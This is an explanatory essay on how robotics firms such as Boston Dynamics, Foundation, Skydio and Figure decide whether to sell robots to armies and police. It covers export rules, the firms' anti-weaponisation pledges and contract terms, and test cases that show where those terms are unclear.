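Arms-export control probably affects an ordinary robotics company more deeply than any other burden of military work. The US State Department must approve exports of any equipment on its list of military items, which includes armed ground vehicles. Showing controlled drawings to a foreigner counts as an export, even within the same office. Permanent residents are exempt, but engineers on work visas are not, and robotics teams hire many people from abroad. The company has to get a licence for each visa holder or keep them off the project. Deliberate violations can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

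The controls can also spread to civilian products. For example, a company might design a stronger leg joint for an armed quadruped and then use it in its factory model to save money. If the joint counts as military, a German carmaker that bought the factory model may need American permission to move it to a plant abroad, and the US would almost certainly refuse permission for a plant in China. Companies can mostly avoid this by keeping military parts out of civilian machines. They should also check their contracts, because some experimental electronics go on the arms list just because the Pentagon paid for them, unless the contract identifies a civilian use as well.

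A company needs a security clearance to do classified work, and a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it. Individual clearances normally go only to American citizens. Foreign owners have to give up some control over the part of the business that does classified work, which would affect both Boston Dynamics and Ghost because they have South Korean owners. Police orders and most sales of ordinary robots to armies don't involve any of these requirements.

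Some investors are not allowed to fund weapons. Venture funds raise money from pension funds, universities and public lenders, which often write exclusions into their agreements. The European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, has a subsidiary that is a major backer of European venture funds. The bank still does not finance weapons or ammunition, and until May 2024 it also turned down dual-use projects that expected less than half of their revenue from civilian customers. A start-up that took money with such exclusions and now wants to sell an armed robot may have to buy the investor out or put the armed business in a separate company. Investors now want to put so much money into defence companies that this is less of an obstacle than it was, at least for American firms.

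Procurement rules may deter more companies from military work than ethical objections do. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms that varied in size and in experience with the Pentagon, then interviewed some of them about their answers. He found that the firms considered the Pentagon an attractive customer, but that its contract law and buying procedures were among the biggest obstacles to working with it. They wanted quick awards, negotiable terms and room to change the product along the way, and they disliked fixed requirements and rules that no commercial customer would impose.

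Bowne also asked whether the firms trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically, whether they were comfortable with lethal uses and whether they feared for their image. But his main conclusion is that better contracts are the way to attract more firms. Bowne is an American military lawyer, and companies that object strongly to military work are probably less likely to answer his questions. His thesis is therefore better evidence about firms that are open to the work than about firms that have ruled it out. The thesis also covers AI firms in general, and a robot maker with a factory and customers in 30 countries has more to lose from export rules.

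### Customers and the public

Robert Playter of Boston Dynamics feared in 2022 that armed robots would make the public lose trust in all robots. Nobody seems to have tested exactly that, but a large survey tested something similar.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people that Ipsos conducted in January 2026 in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland. The researchers registered their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to search for a favourable result afterwards. They asked about six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In each group, the AI advised a person in one use, acted with a person in the loop in another and acted alone in the third.

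Support was higher for the non-lethal uses and fell as the AI did more by itself. AI that kills with no person involved was the least popular use in all nine countries. Otherwise people did not distinguish much between the uses. The best predictor of support was whether someone thought AI in general was beneficial, followed by whether they were hawkish about military force. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for views of the fully autonomous weapon.

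The researchers were surprised to find that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought their country needed to have something so dangerous. People who expect AI to be powerful may also rate both its dangers and its military value highly.

These findings count against the strong version of Playter's claim. If armed machines repelled most people, support should collapse as soon as AI is involved in killing, but it declines only gradually until no person is involved. A company that sells an army cargo carriers, or even remotely operated weapons, probably won't face general outrage, but one that sells autonomous weapons is much more likely to.

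A weaker version of the claim still holds, because opinions of everyday AI and military AI are correlated. Jungherr and his co-authors suspect that everyday experience shapes views of military AI, but a survey taken at one moment can't show which opinion came first. Videos of robot dogs with rifles could also turn people against the robot dog at work, as Playter feared. The survey asked about what armies do, not about the companies that supply them, and someone may want her country's army to have armed robots and still not want the same brand in her mother's care home. The respondents answered before the US air strikes on Iran later in 2026, after which reports of civilian deaths drew attention to AI in targeting.

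Boston Dynamics has sold openly to police for years, and most of its customers are still industrial, so selling unarmed robots to police has not visibly driven other customers away. Protests in 2021 led New York's police to end their lease with the company, but the department bought two Spots two years later. This record is weak evidence of how customers would react to armed robots, which the company doesn't sell.

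### Foundation, a humanoid maker that said yes

Foundation, the San Francisco company that wants to build humanoid soldiers, first pitched its robots for factories and warehouses. Sankaet Pathak, Mike LeBlanc and Arjun Sethi founded it in 2024, and it turned towards defence during 2025. The change prompted at least two employees to quit, a former employee told the San Francisco Focal (Focal News, *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields*, 2026). "Nobody was comfortable with it," the former employee said.

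Eric Trump, a son of the president, invested in the company and became its chief strategy adviser. The Next Web reported that the company sought $500 million at a valuation of more than $3 billion and set a target of 50,000 robots by 2027. Pathak said it had built about ten by September 2026 (Tangermann, 2026, *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying*).

Foundation's best-known claim is its $24 million Pentagon contract. Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* presented the contract as a recent award in April 2026, when Pathak and Trump were guests on the programme. Two months earlier, *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (Abdullahi, 2026) had put the company's military contracts at $18 million or more. But the San Francisco Focal found no $24 million award to Foundation in federal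 spending records. Foundation's subsidiary, Boardwalk Robotics, holds four contracts worth $3.22 million in total.

Boardwalk, which Foundation bought in 2024, may be the explanation. *Eric Trump's Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees* (Wilkins, 2026) treats the $24 million as real and traces it to that purchase. Boardwalk's research partner, the institute IHMC, won a separate award about a year before the broadcast, so the larger number may include money that went to IHMC. If so, the work exists, but Foundation never had most of the money.

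The evidence for the claim about Ukraine is weaker. In February 2026 Foundation said it had sent two Phantom robots there to test supply runs and reconnaissance. The company called this the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat theatre, according to The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*. Other outlets repeated the claim. But Craig Smith, a journalist who travelled with the team, told the Focal that the robots never crossed the border, and Brave1 confirmed that no demonstration took place. LeBlanc later wrote that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo". Pathak's statement that the robots helped move large objects in Ukraine is hard to reconcile with these accounts.

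The robots' abilities are also in doubt. During a visit in July, the older Phantom model failed to load a mortar shell in 15 minutes, although Foundation had released footage of a successful attempt in May. After watching a video of the demonstration, Scott Patterson, a former Marine who runs a robotics laundry start-up, questioned the need for a humanoid and told the Focal that you could just make an auto turret.

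In an August 2026 interview for *Humanoid robots could patrol southern border, CEO pitches* (Picasso, 2026), Pathak proposed that Phantoms could watch the Mexican border. He said that Foundation was talking to almost every national security body and was "starting to negotiate contracts". DHS replied that it had no pilots, active prime contracts or non-contractual agreements with the company, as quoted in eWeek's *Humanoid Robots at the US Border*. Both statements can be true, because an agency will hold talks with almost any supplier and watch its demonstration without committing to buy anything. Prime contracts are also the only contracts the denial covers, so Foundation could be working under another contractor, though nobody has reported any such work.

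Eric Trump's role led Senator Elizabeth Warren to call the contracts "corruption in plain sight". The records make the charge harder to judge, because $3.22 million in contracts seems too little to justify the expense of recruiting a president's son. But the connection might be useful mostly for winning future contracts, or for persuading investors that they will come. A robotics company that recruits a politician's relative should expect people to doubt every contract it wins, including those it deserves.

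By autumn, Foundation was running out of money. It had paid staff about two days late in August, after an investor provided a loan, and it missed payroll on 30 October, according to Economy Media's *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup Foundation Misses Payroll, CNBC Says* (2026). Faisal's *Eric Trump-Backed Humanoid Startup Foundation Loses Staff Health Benefits* (2026) reports that employees had last been paid on 15 October and learned in November that their health cover had ended too. The company blamed its benefits administrator, which disputed this.

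Meanwhile, Pathak had borrowed $4.6 million from the company to buy a house. He approved the loan himself in August 2025, when he was the only board member, according to court documents described in Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026). The loan was larger than all of Boardwalk's contracts in the federal records combined.

LeBlanc, who had spoken of a moral imperative to send robots to war, pressed Pathak to repay it. Pathak fired him on 25 November, and the following week LeBlanc sued Pathak and the company in Los Angeles for wrongful termination, defamation and unpaid wages. In his complaint, LeBlanc calls Pathak a "serial fraudster" and puts Foundation's debts to suppliers and other creditors at about $7 million. Foundation had cited "embezzlement, misappropriation, or fraud" as its reason for firing him. No court has ruled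 on these claims (Faisal, 2026, *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit*).

This case is weak evidence about selling to armies, because a house loan and a dispute between founders could have sunk a warehouse-robot company too. Pathak's previous company, the financial-technology firm Synapse, had no military business and filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. An estimated $85 million of customers' money was missing amid disputes between Synapse and its partner banks, according to American Banker's *Former Synapse CEO raises $11 million for his new robotics startup*. Ghost Robotics is a fairer test of whether a maker of legged robots can survive on military customers. It has shipped more than 1,000 robots and found a buyer for the business.

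Foundation's Pathak told Semafor that he wanted to "validate this year and scale next year". Armies rarely buy that quickly, and a company that hires and orders parts for the scale it hopes to reach has to pay for the staff and parts in the meantime. One South Korean manufacturer sued Foundation for $1.25 million over parts it had made for a planned run of 100 robots. Foundation's experience also shows that a claim can spread widely before anyone checks it against a public spending database, which takes a few minutes to search.

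### Who decides

Pathak could approve his own loan because he was the only board member. Few companies are that simple, and decisions about military work usually involve engineers, advisers and managers who disagree. Three disputes show how much influence each group had.

At Google, the first objections came from staff. In 2017 the company joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Many employees learned of it only in early 2018. More than 3,000 signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would let the contract expire the next year, and it published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms.

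Managers had told staff that Maven was worth only $9 million, though leaked emails included a forecast of as much as $250 million a year. That October, Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles and that it lacked certifications for parts of it, so ethics was only part of the reason. Maven continued without Google. In 2024 the data company Palantir won a $480 million contract for the system, and a year later the Pentagon raised the contract's limit to about $1.3 billion.

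The staff's victory lasted less than seven years. On 4 February 2025 Google removed from its principles the list of uses it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In the new text, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but doesn't rule out any weapon.

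By then employees had less power to object. Google had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it fired about 50 people over protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The 2018 protest probably worked because Google was competing for scarce AI researchers who could easily find other jobs. Robotics companies are in a similar position now, since few people can train a walking controller. If a firm with 80 engineers loses the four who understand its controller, its next product may be delayed by a year, so those four have more influence than their job titles suggest.

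Axon set up an ethics board of outside advisers in 2018, and in 2019 it accepted the board's advice to keep face recognition off its body cameras. In 2022 the board spent months reviewing a proposal to let a few police forces try Taser-armed drones, and voted 8–4 against it. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools, a use the board had never reviewed. Within days Smith had paused the project and nine of the 12 board members had resigned, among them Ryan Calo, the law professor who is wary of police robots.

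Smith was free to ignore the vote because the board could only advise. Its members could influence him mainly by threatening to leave, and they could leave only once. In Smith's defence, a school shooting makes delay feel indecent, and he did stop. But a company that wants advice to count in a crisis has to agree beforehand on a rule that slows the chief executive down, such as announcing no new weapon until the board has reported on it.

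Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior manager at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March 2026 over the company's deal with the Pentagon. In late February, OpenAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks, hours after its rival Anthropic refused to accept unconditional military use. Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026) and other early reports called her the head of robotics. OpenAI responded that she had run hardware and operations within the robotics division, which somebody else led, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026).

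Kalinowski wrote that AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". AFP's *OpenAI senior robotics exec resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026) quotes her complaint that OpenAI rushed the announcement "without the guardrails defined". She called this mainly a governance issue.

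OpenAI answered that the agreement already prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to TechBriefly (2026). But its chief executive, Sam Altman, also said he would amend the deal to prohibit spying on Americans. This suggests the first text was unclear, so Kalinowski seems to have had a point about the haste. Her resignation drew more public attention to the problem, but the deal went ahead.

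In all three companies the chief executive or senior managers made the final decision, and everyone else could only make that decision more damaging to the company. Owners can overrule these executives, so Boston Dynamics' promise not to arm its robots lasts only as long as Hyundai, its owner, allows it to. An engineer who joins a robotics company because of such a promise should ask who can change it, and whether staff would hear about a change before the press reports it.

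## Writing the rule: where companies draw their lines

In July 2020 the American drone maker Skydio published a list of principles that included "We will not put weapons on our drones." About five years later, US soldiers at a training area in Grafenwoehr, Germany, dropped live hand grenades from a Skydio drone with a 3D-printed release mechanism. According to DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026), some people inside Skydio wanted the company to stop such tests but lost the argument.

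DroneXL's editor thinks the grenade tests were exactly what Skydio had promised not to do. But the promise, read literally, covers only what Skydio itself does, and the Army put the grenades on the drone. Anyone who joined the company because of the promise probably thought it covered more.

A company that wants to limit how people use its robots can base the limit on the customer, the product, the task, how much the robot decides for itself, or whether the use is legal. Suppose an army wants a remotely operated machine gun on a wheeled robot, and a police force wants a quadruped to film a demonstration. A company that refuses to sell to armies, or to arm any robot, would turn down the army. A company could sell the gun if its only rule were against arming legged robots, or against building autonomous weapons, or if it accepted every lawful use. All five rules would allow the police sale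 if filming the demonstration was legal.

### Customer, autonomy and law

Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, draws its line mainly by customer. Figure's founder promises in *Roadmap to a positive future powered by AI* not to place the robots "in military or defense applications", or in roles that require them to harm people. Figure therefore doesn't have to investigate what an army would do with them.

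But the founder doesn't mention police forces, border agencies or private security firms, and most of their jobs don't require anyone to inflict harm. Under this rule, a Figure humanoid could guard a detention centre but could not clear mines for an army. It is also unclear where "defense applications" end, for example whether a warehouse firm would have to stop using Figure robots if it won a contract to pack army rations.

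Clearpath, a Canadian maker of wheeled robots, pledged in August 2014 not to develop killer robots. It had 56 employees at the time, and its clients included the Canadian and American defence departments. Ryan Gariepy, who wrote the pledge, defined killer robots as systems in which "a human does not make the final decision" to take a potentially lethal action. In the letter, reprinted in full in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014), he called for an international ban on them but wrote that Clearpath would go on supplying its military clients with autonomous systems, especially for logistics, reconnaissance, and search and rescue. In 2017 he and the founders of other AI and robotics companies asked the United Nations to treat the matter as critical, according to Clearpath Robotics (2017).

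Gariepy's definition is clearer than most of what other companies have published, and it suited a firm that wanted to keep its military clients. Under the 2014 pledge, Clearpath could still have built a robot with a machine gun that a soldier fires by remote control. It could arguably also have built one whose software picks the target and whose operator only approves the choice.

Skydio now relies mostly on the law to limit how governments use its drones, and adds almost no restrictions of its own. Its current terms of service forbid customers from using the drones as a weapon or as part of a weapons system, "except for lawful government actions". An earlier clause in the same terms goes further and exempts "duly authorized governmental actions" from the general duty to use the drones only as the terms allow.

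The law allows a great deal. DroneXL's editor watched New York police fly Skydio drones over the "No Kings" protests. The drones hovered above the crowd, landed only for new batteries, then returned to the same spot. Adam Bry, Skydio's chief executive, had compared the company's drones to a "flying body camera" that goes to a known emergency. Skydio's terms would not have barred the police from using them over a lawful protest.

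Bry's main argument against stricter rules is that they mostly affect the wrong people, because responsible buyers read the terms and go elsewhere while terrorists and hostile states ignore them. He is right about terrorists, but companies write their terms for customers who sign contracts, and dozens of police units have bought Spot even though its maker forbids them to arm it. DroneXL's editor takes Bry's argument seriously but notes that his position also removes every limit on what Skydio can sell.

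Skydio's 2020 principles were still on its website in late November 2026. In them, the company bans weapons, promises not to sell to "repressive regimes" and opposes fully autonomous lethal weapons, a position Bry has not withdrawn. The contract, on a separate page, makes an exception to the weapons ban for governments, and the contract takes precedence.

### The 2022 letter

The best-known rule in the industry is a letter signed by six companies, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, which the Swiss signatory ANYbotics has posted on its site. The companies promise not to weaponize "our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop that enables advanced robotics, and not to support others in doing so.

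Each adjective narrows the promise. "General-purpose" excludes machines that signatories design only for armies. The signatories don't define "advanced-mobility", but elsewhere they describe robots that can reach places earlier machines could not. That description clearly covers Spot and the other legged robots, but it may not cover Clearpath's Husky, a wheeled robot for rough ground, because earlier wheeled robots could already drive over rough ground. If it doesn't, Clearpath could put a remotely controlled gun on a Husky without breaking either of its promises.

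The promise also covers software, which closes part of this gap. If Boston Dynamics designed an armed quadruped only for the US Army, the robot would not be general-purpose, but it would almost certainly walk with software the company had developed for Spot, and that would break the promise. A company that bought its walking software from someone else could build such a robot without breaking the promise.

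The signatories also don't define "weaponize". At the end of the letter, they ask others not to enable "the attachment of weaponry" to such robots, which suggests they were thinking of guns bolted to a robot's back. An unarmed robot that knocks someone down or pins them against a wall may fall outside the promise. The signatories do say that people could misuse robots to invade civil rights or to threaten or intimidate others, but they promise to act only on weapons.

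The signatories seem to have worried mainly about private individuals. Their letter refers to a few people who had publicised "makeshift efforts" to arm commercial robots, and Boston Dynamics' chief executive gave Axios the same explanation. The signatories add that they are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use to defend themselves and uphold their laws.

This sentence gives little support for arming robots for governments, because it concerns what the companies criticise, and their promise has no exception for armies or police. It does let the signatories sell to armies that use missiles and armed drones without condemning those weapons. The word "existing" is odd, because Ghost Robotics had shown a quadruped with a rifle a year before the letter, and an army that had bought one could argue that the signatories had no objection to it.

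For enforcement, the signatories promise to review customers' plans "when possible" and to "explore" technical features that could reduce the risk, but a company could keep both promises without turning down an order.

### Boston Dynamics' principles

Boston Dynamics publishes ethical principles that are broader than the letter. The company says it will not authorize or work with people who wish to use its robots "as weapons or autonomous targeting systems". This can include using a robot's own weight and strength as a weapon. In 2022, Gizmodo asked in *Boston Dynamics Promises Not to Make a Robocop* whether a Spot or an Atlas stomping someone to death would break the principles. A spokesperson replied that the company's terms prohibit using its robots to harm people.

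The principles don't define a weapon either, but the company has applied the word broadly. In 2021 a group of artists put a paintball gun on a Spot and let people steer it around a gallery over the internet. Boston Dynamics condemned the project and said it objected to any portrayal of its technology that promotes violence, harm or intimidation.

On surveillance, Boston Dynamics promises only that it won't support uses that violate privacy and civil-rights laws. It acknowledges that computer vision and software that identifies people raise questions of ethics and bias, but doesn't commit to any answers. A police force that legally ran face recognition on Spot's video would not violate the company's principles. Like Skydio, Boston Dynamics leaves limits on surveillance to legislators, though it sets its own limit on weapons.

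Boston Dynamics also says it is willing to work with American federal, state and local governments "and their allies". It doesn't list the allies or say what happens if one becomes repressive. Government work must stay within the company's terms, which it says prohibit "weaponization, targeting and violation of privacy and civil rights laws". This wording rules out all targeting, while the company's promise about weapons covers only autonomous targeting, a difference that matters to any army that wants to use Spot as a scout.

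The December 2025 revision of Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) adds a third version of the rule. It forbids customers to hurt or intimidate people or animals with the robot on purpose, to turn it into a weapon, or to use it "to enable any weapon". Its list of prohibited uses doesn't mention targeting, but customers also agree to follow the ethical principles. The ban on intimidation is unusual and could apply widely. At Hyannis, a trooper steered a Spot up the stairs after a man with a rifle, probably to keep him in view. The terms allow that, but they would forbid doing the same thing to frighten him.

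### The policies compared

ANYbotics and Agility Robotics, two other signatories, have said less about their own rules. ANYbotics republished the letter. Agility's *Safeguarding America’s Humanoid Future*, a 2026 policy paper, asks the US government to create ways to buy humanoids for logistics in civil agencies and defence, and for dual-use work "without weaponization". Agility's Digit robot moves plastic crates, so an army depot would be a natural customer, but Agility doesn't say what those crates would contain.

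Foundation, which builds armed humanoids, uses other companies' promises not to weaponize their robots as a selling point. Its *Master Plan* says most American humanoid makers have made this commitment, and contrasts their robots with its own.

| Policy | Line drawn | Exceptions and gaps | Enforcement promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 letter, as published by ANYbotics | No weapons on "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or their software | No objection to technologies that states already use | Review of customers' plans "when possible"; work on technical safeguards |
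| Boston Dynamics | No use as weapons or for autonomous targeting; no breach of privacy or civil-rights law | Serves US governments and their allies | "Appropriate measures" against misuse; its terms let it disable a robot |
| Agility Robotics | No weaponization | Seeks defence logistics work | None beyond the 2022 letter |
| Figure | No military or defence work; no roles that require harming people | Doesn't mention police or border agencies | None |
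| Skydio, 2020 principles | No weapons on its drones; no sales to repressive regimes | Welcomes public agencies in "free societies" | "Appropriate measures" if drones fall into the wrong hands |
| Skydio, current terms | No use as a weapon | Lawful government actions | Can suspend accounts and deactivate software |
| Clearpath, 2014, as published by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | No lethal systems without a human's final decision | Keeps its military clients | None |

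### Six test cases

Gizmodo put several hard cases to Boston Dynamics in 2022, including a robot that opens a door before police shoot someone and a robot that hands out ammunition. The company did not say directly whether such uses would break its rules, and referred to a blog post about its work with police, fire brigades and armies. The six cases below include these two. The table assumes that every company sells a robot that could do the job and that the customer acts within the law. "Silent" means that the text doesn't settle the question, which in practice usually leaves the customer free to go ahead.

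| Case | 2022 letter | Boston Dynamics | Figure | Clearpath, 2014 | Skydio's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police inspect a suspicious package | Silent | Allows | Silent | Silent | Allows |
| An army carries ammunition | Silent | Probably forbids | Forbids | Allows | Allows |
| Police open a door before an armed raid | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Allows |
| Police release tear gas | Probably forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Silent | Allows |
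| An army spots targets for a human shooter | Silent | Probably forbids | Forbids | Allows | Allows |
| A border agency patrols at night | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Allows |

Boston Dynamics lists inspecting suspicious packages among the good public-safety uses of its robots, along with checking unexploded bombs and detecting dangerous gas. After inspecting a package, bomb squads often destroy it with a disrupter, a device that fires a jet of water or a projectile to break a bomb apart before it can explode. A disrupter works much like a gun, but officers aim it at a package, and Boston Dynamics' terms don't say whether it counts as a weapon. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* avoids this problem by naming "disrupter technology" separately and letting police use it on explosives.

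**Carrying ammunition.** Few people would call a robot weaponized because it carries a crate of cartridges, so the 2022 letter probably doesn't apply. Boston Dynamics' ban on enabling "any weapon" probably does, since a rifle is useless without cartridges. But a tank also needs fuel, and a sniper needs water. If "enable" covers everything a soldier needs in order to shoot, the company can sell armies almost nothing. If it covers only parts of a weapon, such as a gun mount or a trigger, carrying ammunition is allowed. The ban has at least two plausible readings, and a customer could honestly choose one the company didn't intend.

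Boston Dynamics sells police an arm for its Spot robot that can open doors. In *Testimony of Jason Fiorillo* (2026), the company's chief legal officer told a House subcommittee that federal and military agencies use its robots for "safer entry" into places such as confined or possibly toxic spaces. An armed raid is somewhat different, because if officers shoot someone seconds after Spot opens the door, the robot has helped them reach that person, even though it harmed no one itself and the officers could have used a battering ram.

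The company's rule on civil-rights law matters more here than its rule on weapons. If police needed a warrant and had none, opening the door would be an illegal search and break the terms. If they had a valid warrant, using Spot at the door would probably be acceptable unless they chose it to terrify the people inside. None of the texts addresses the main worry, which is that safer entry might encourage police to raid more homes.

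**Releasing tear gas.** Tear gas works by causing pain, so using a robot to release it on someone is deliberate harm, which Boston Dynamics' terms forbid. Police often use gas to get someone out of a house alive, which is a good reason to use it, but the terms make no exception for harm with a good purpose. The 2022 letter is less clear because it doesn't state whether irritants are weapons. A Massachusetts bill counts them as weapons. EFF wants cities to go further and ban robots from using any physical force on people, including pepper spray, rubber bullets and Tasers.

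**Spotting targets for a human shooter.** A soldier steers a Spot to the edge of a wood, sees an enemy machine-gun crew through its camera and radios their position to a sniper. Boston Dynamics' promise about weapons doesn't cover this, because the robot is not a weapon and the soldier, not the robot, found the crew. But the company says elsewhere that its terms prohibit "targeting", and it doesn't limit this to autonomous targeting. Telling a sniper where to aim also arguably enables his rifle, so the company probably forbids this use. Clearpath's 2014 pledge allows it, since Gariepy listed reconnaissance among the jobs he wanted to keep and a human decides whether to fire.

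A ban on targeting is hard to apply to police. In St. Petersburg, Florida, officers used a Spot robot to see whether a kidnapping suspect was armed. If he had raised a gun, they could have used the same video to see where to shoot. Boston Dynamics can hardly object to officers learning that a man is armed, so it has to distinguish between watching him and helping someone aim at him, though the robot may go from one to the other within a second.

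Most of the policies hardly restrict night patrols of a border, the use that most worries critics of border agencies. Figure's rule covers armies but not border agencies. Boston Dynamics supports customers who keep the public safe, and Fiorillo said that its government customers, who include the Department of Homeland Security, use its robots to guard the perimeters of high-value sites. The company's ban on uses that violate civil-rights law restricts little at the border, because American law gives agents more freedom there. For example, Border Patrol agents may enter private land, though not homes, without a warrant within 25 miles of the border.

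A robot that reports people to agents does not directly harm anyone. Using a robot to chase a family at night could break the ban on intimidation, but only if the agents meant to frighten the family. The ICE contract that Terpstra reported is for searching dangerous places such as tunnels, so it is closer to the package inspection than to the patrol.

The six signatories' letter gives a probable answer in only one of the six cases. It is still useful on mounted weapons, which are its subject, and a rifle on a Spot would plainly break it. But a company that wants to reassure its staff about police raids or border patrols needs a different rule. Skydio's terms give a clear answer in every case, and the answer is always yes for a government acting within the law.

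### A clearer clause

The vaguest words in these policies are probably Boston Dynamics' ban on using Spot "to enable any weapon". A clause that settled five of the six cases might run:

> The customer will not use the robot, or let anyone else use it, to (1) carry, aim, fire or release anything designed or used to kill, injure or incapacitate a person, including tear gas and other irritants; (2) take weapons or ammunition to anyone who may use them against a person; or (3) find or follow a person so that someone can shoot them. The customer may use the robot to inspect, move or disable explosives, including with a disrupter, and to open doors and look inside before officers lawfully enter.

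The first item includes the words "or used" because of Dallas, where police killed a man with plastic explosive. A lawyer could argue that the explosive, which is also used to demolish buildings, was not designed to hurt anyone. This clause would have allowed everything the police did at Hyannis, because they put the tear gas into the house without using the robot, and Ragosa used Spot to keep track of the man.

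A company that adopted the clause would lose some military customers. Ukrainian ground robots carry ammunition along with food and water, and no brigade would separate them to satisfy a supplier. Army scouts who find the enemy often want someone to fire at them. A company that wants to help Ukraine should delete the second item, and one that wants to sell scouting robots should delete the third. Staff would then know that the robots may help soldiers shoot, which they can't tell from the word "enable".

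The third item also depends on what the operator intends. An officer watching a gunman through Spot's camera may not know whether she is keeping track of him or helping a sniper until the sniper asks where he is. No wording removes that problem, but a ban on sending the robot's video directly to a sniper would reduce it.

The clause doesn't cover the sixth case, the border patrol, because no weapon is involved. A company that objects to the patrol has to write a rule about people, for instance that customers may not use the robot to search for or follow anyone except to rescue them or protect someone from immediate danger. That rule would still let the company sell robots for inspecting tunnels. It would also bar police from using Spot to track down a burglar, so a company that objects to the patrol but not to the police use will have to name border agencies in its rule.

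## Checking buyers, writing limits into contracts and acting on misuse

In 2020 Boston Dynamics began selling its Spot robot online, for just under $75,000, to American buyers who agreed not to arm it or use it to hurt or intimidate anyone. Until then, the company had leased more than 150 Spots to customers it selected, according to the Associated Press' *Dog-Like Robot 'Spot' From Boston Dynamics Now On Sale For $75,000* (2020). A company still owns a robot it leases out, but once it sells one, it has to rely on the buyer's promises and on finding out if the buyer breaks them.

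Boston Dynamics publishes its contracts for both arrangements, last revised in December 2025, so a reader can follow an order through them. Suppose a county sheriff's office wants a Spot for its bomb squad.

### Questions before the sale

Boston Dynamics says it works with prospective customers to understand how they plan to use its robots, and stays in touch after the sale. In 2021 it also said it checked purchase requests against the US government's denied persons list, according to Vice's *Boston Dynamics*. The list names people and firms that the Commerce Department has barred from dealing in American exports, so it doesn't help the company assess buyers such as sheriffs.

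The company can learn more by asking what the robot will carry, where its video will go and which other units may borrow it. If the SWAT team may borrow the robot, for example, the company is also deciding whether to help with armed raids. Even honest answers go out of date, since a newly elected sheriff may use the robot differently.

Michael Perry, then Boston Dynamics' vice-president of business development, said in Digital Trends' *They strapped a paintball gun onto a Spot robot* that he had refused "a pretty lucrative sale" to a haunted house that wanted Spot to make visitors jump. This was a strict reading of the company's ban on intimidation, since visitors to a haunted house pay to be frightened. The refusal also depended on the haunted house being candid about its plans. A buyer who had described the same use as a theme-park show might have got a robot, because theme parks were among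 the early customers.

In May 2026 Semafor reported that a firm that supplies equipment to police departments wanted Spot robots that could set off "flash-bang" grenades, which stun people with light and noise. Boston Dynamics' internal ethics committee approved the sale after considering how the robots could make situations safer for police. The contract barred using the robots to control protests and limited their use to incidents involving armed or barricaded suspects or hostages.

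Executives then announced the deal to staff, along with the committee's decision. Employees objected that the company couldn't control when police used the robots. One cited a raid about ten years earlier, unrelated to Boston Dynamics, in which a flash-bang landed in a toddler's crib and critically injured him. Within days, several employees spoke against the deal at a company-wide meeting. Boston Dynamics soon dropped it. A spokesperson said the sale risked "undermining our anti-weaponization pledge".

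The committee had a reasonable argument, because a robot that stuns a gunman may save him from being shot. But a flash-bang is hard to reconcile with a ban on harming or intimidating people for any purpose. The employees' objection about control was also stronger than usual. The buyer was a supplier, so the police who would use the robots might never have signed anything with Boston Dynamics.

A company should settle doubts about a buyer's intended use before it accepts an order. Boston Dynamics' sale terms allow it to cancel an accepted order if the intended use would be illegal, but not simply because it has changed its mind about a legal use.

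### What the buyer signs

If the company approves the order, the sheriff's office has to accept the sale terms, which override any conflicting terms on its own purchase order. They ban weapons, intimidation and illegal use of the robot. When the buyer is a federal agency such as ICE, federal purchasing rules can override some of the supplier's terms.

Breaking these rules voids the warranty and exposes the office to larger claims for damages. Normally neither side can claim indirect losses, such as lost business, from the other, but this protection doesn't apply to a prohibited use. If a video of the sheriff's robot with a shotgun on its back led a hospital to cancel its order, Boston Dynamics could sue the office for the lost sale. The company would have to prove that the hospital cancelled because of the video, which could be difficult.

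The robot also depends on software, which the company licenses rather than sells. The licence ends "automatically and immediately" if the customer uses Spot as a weapon, and the company may then disable some or all of the robot's functions.

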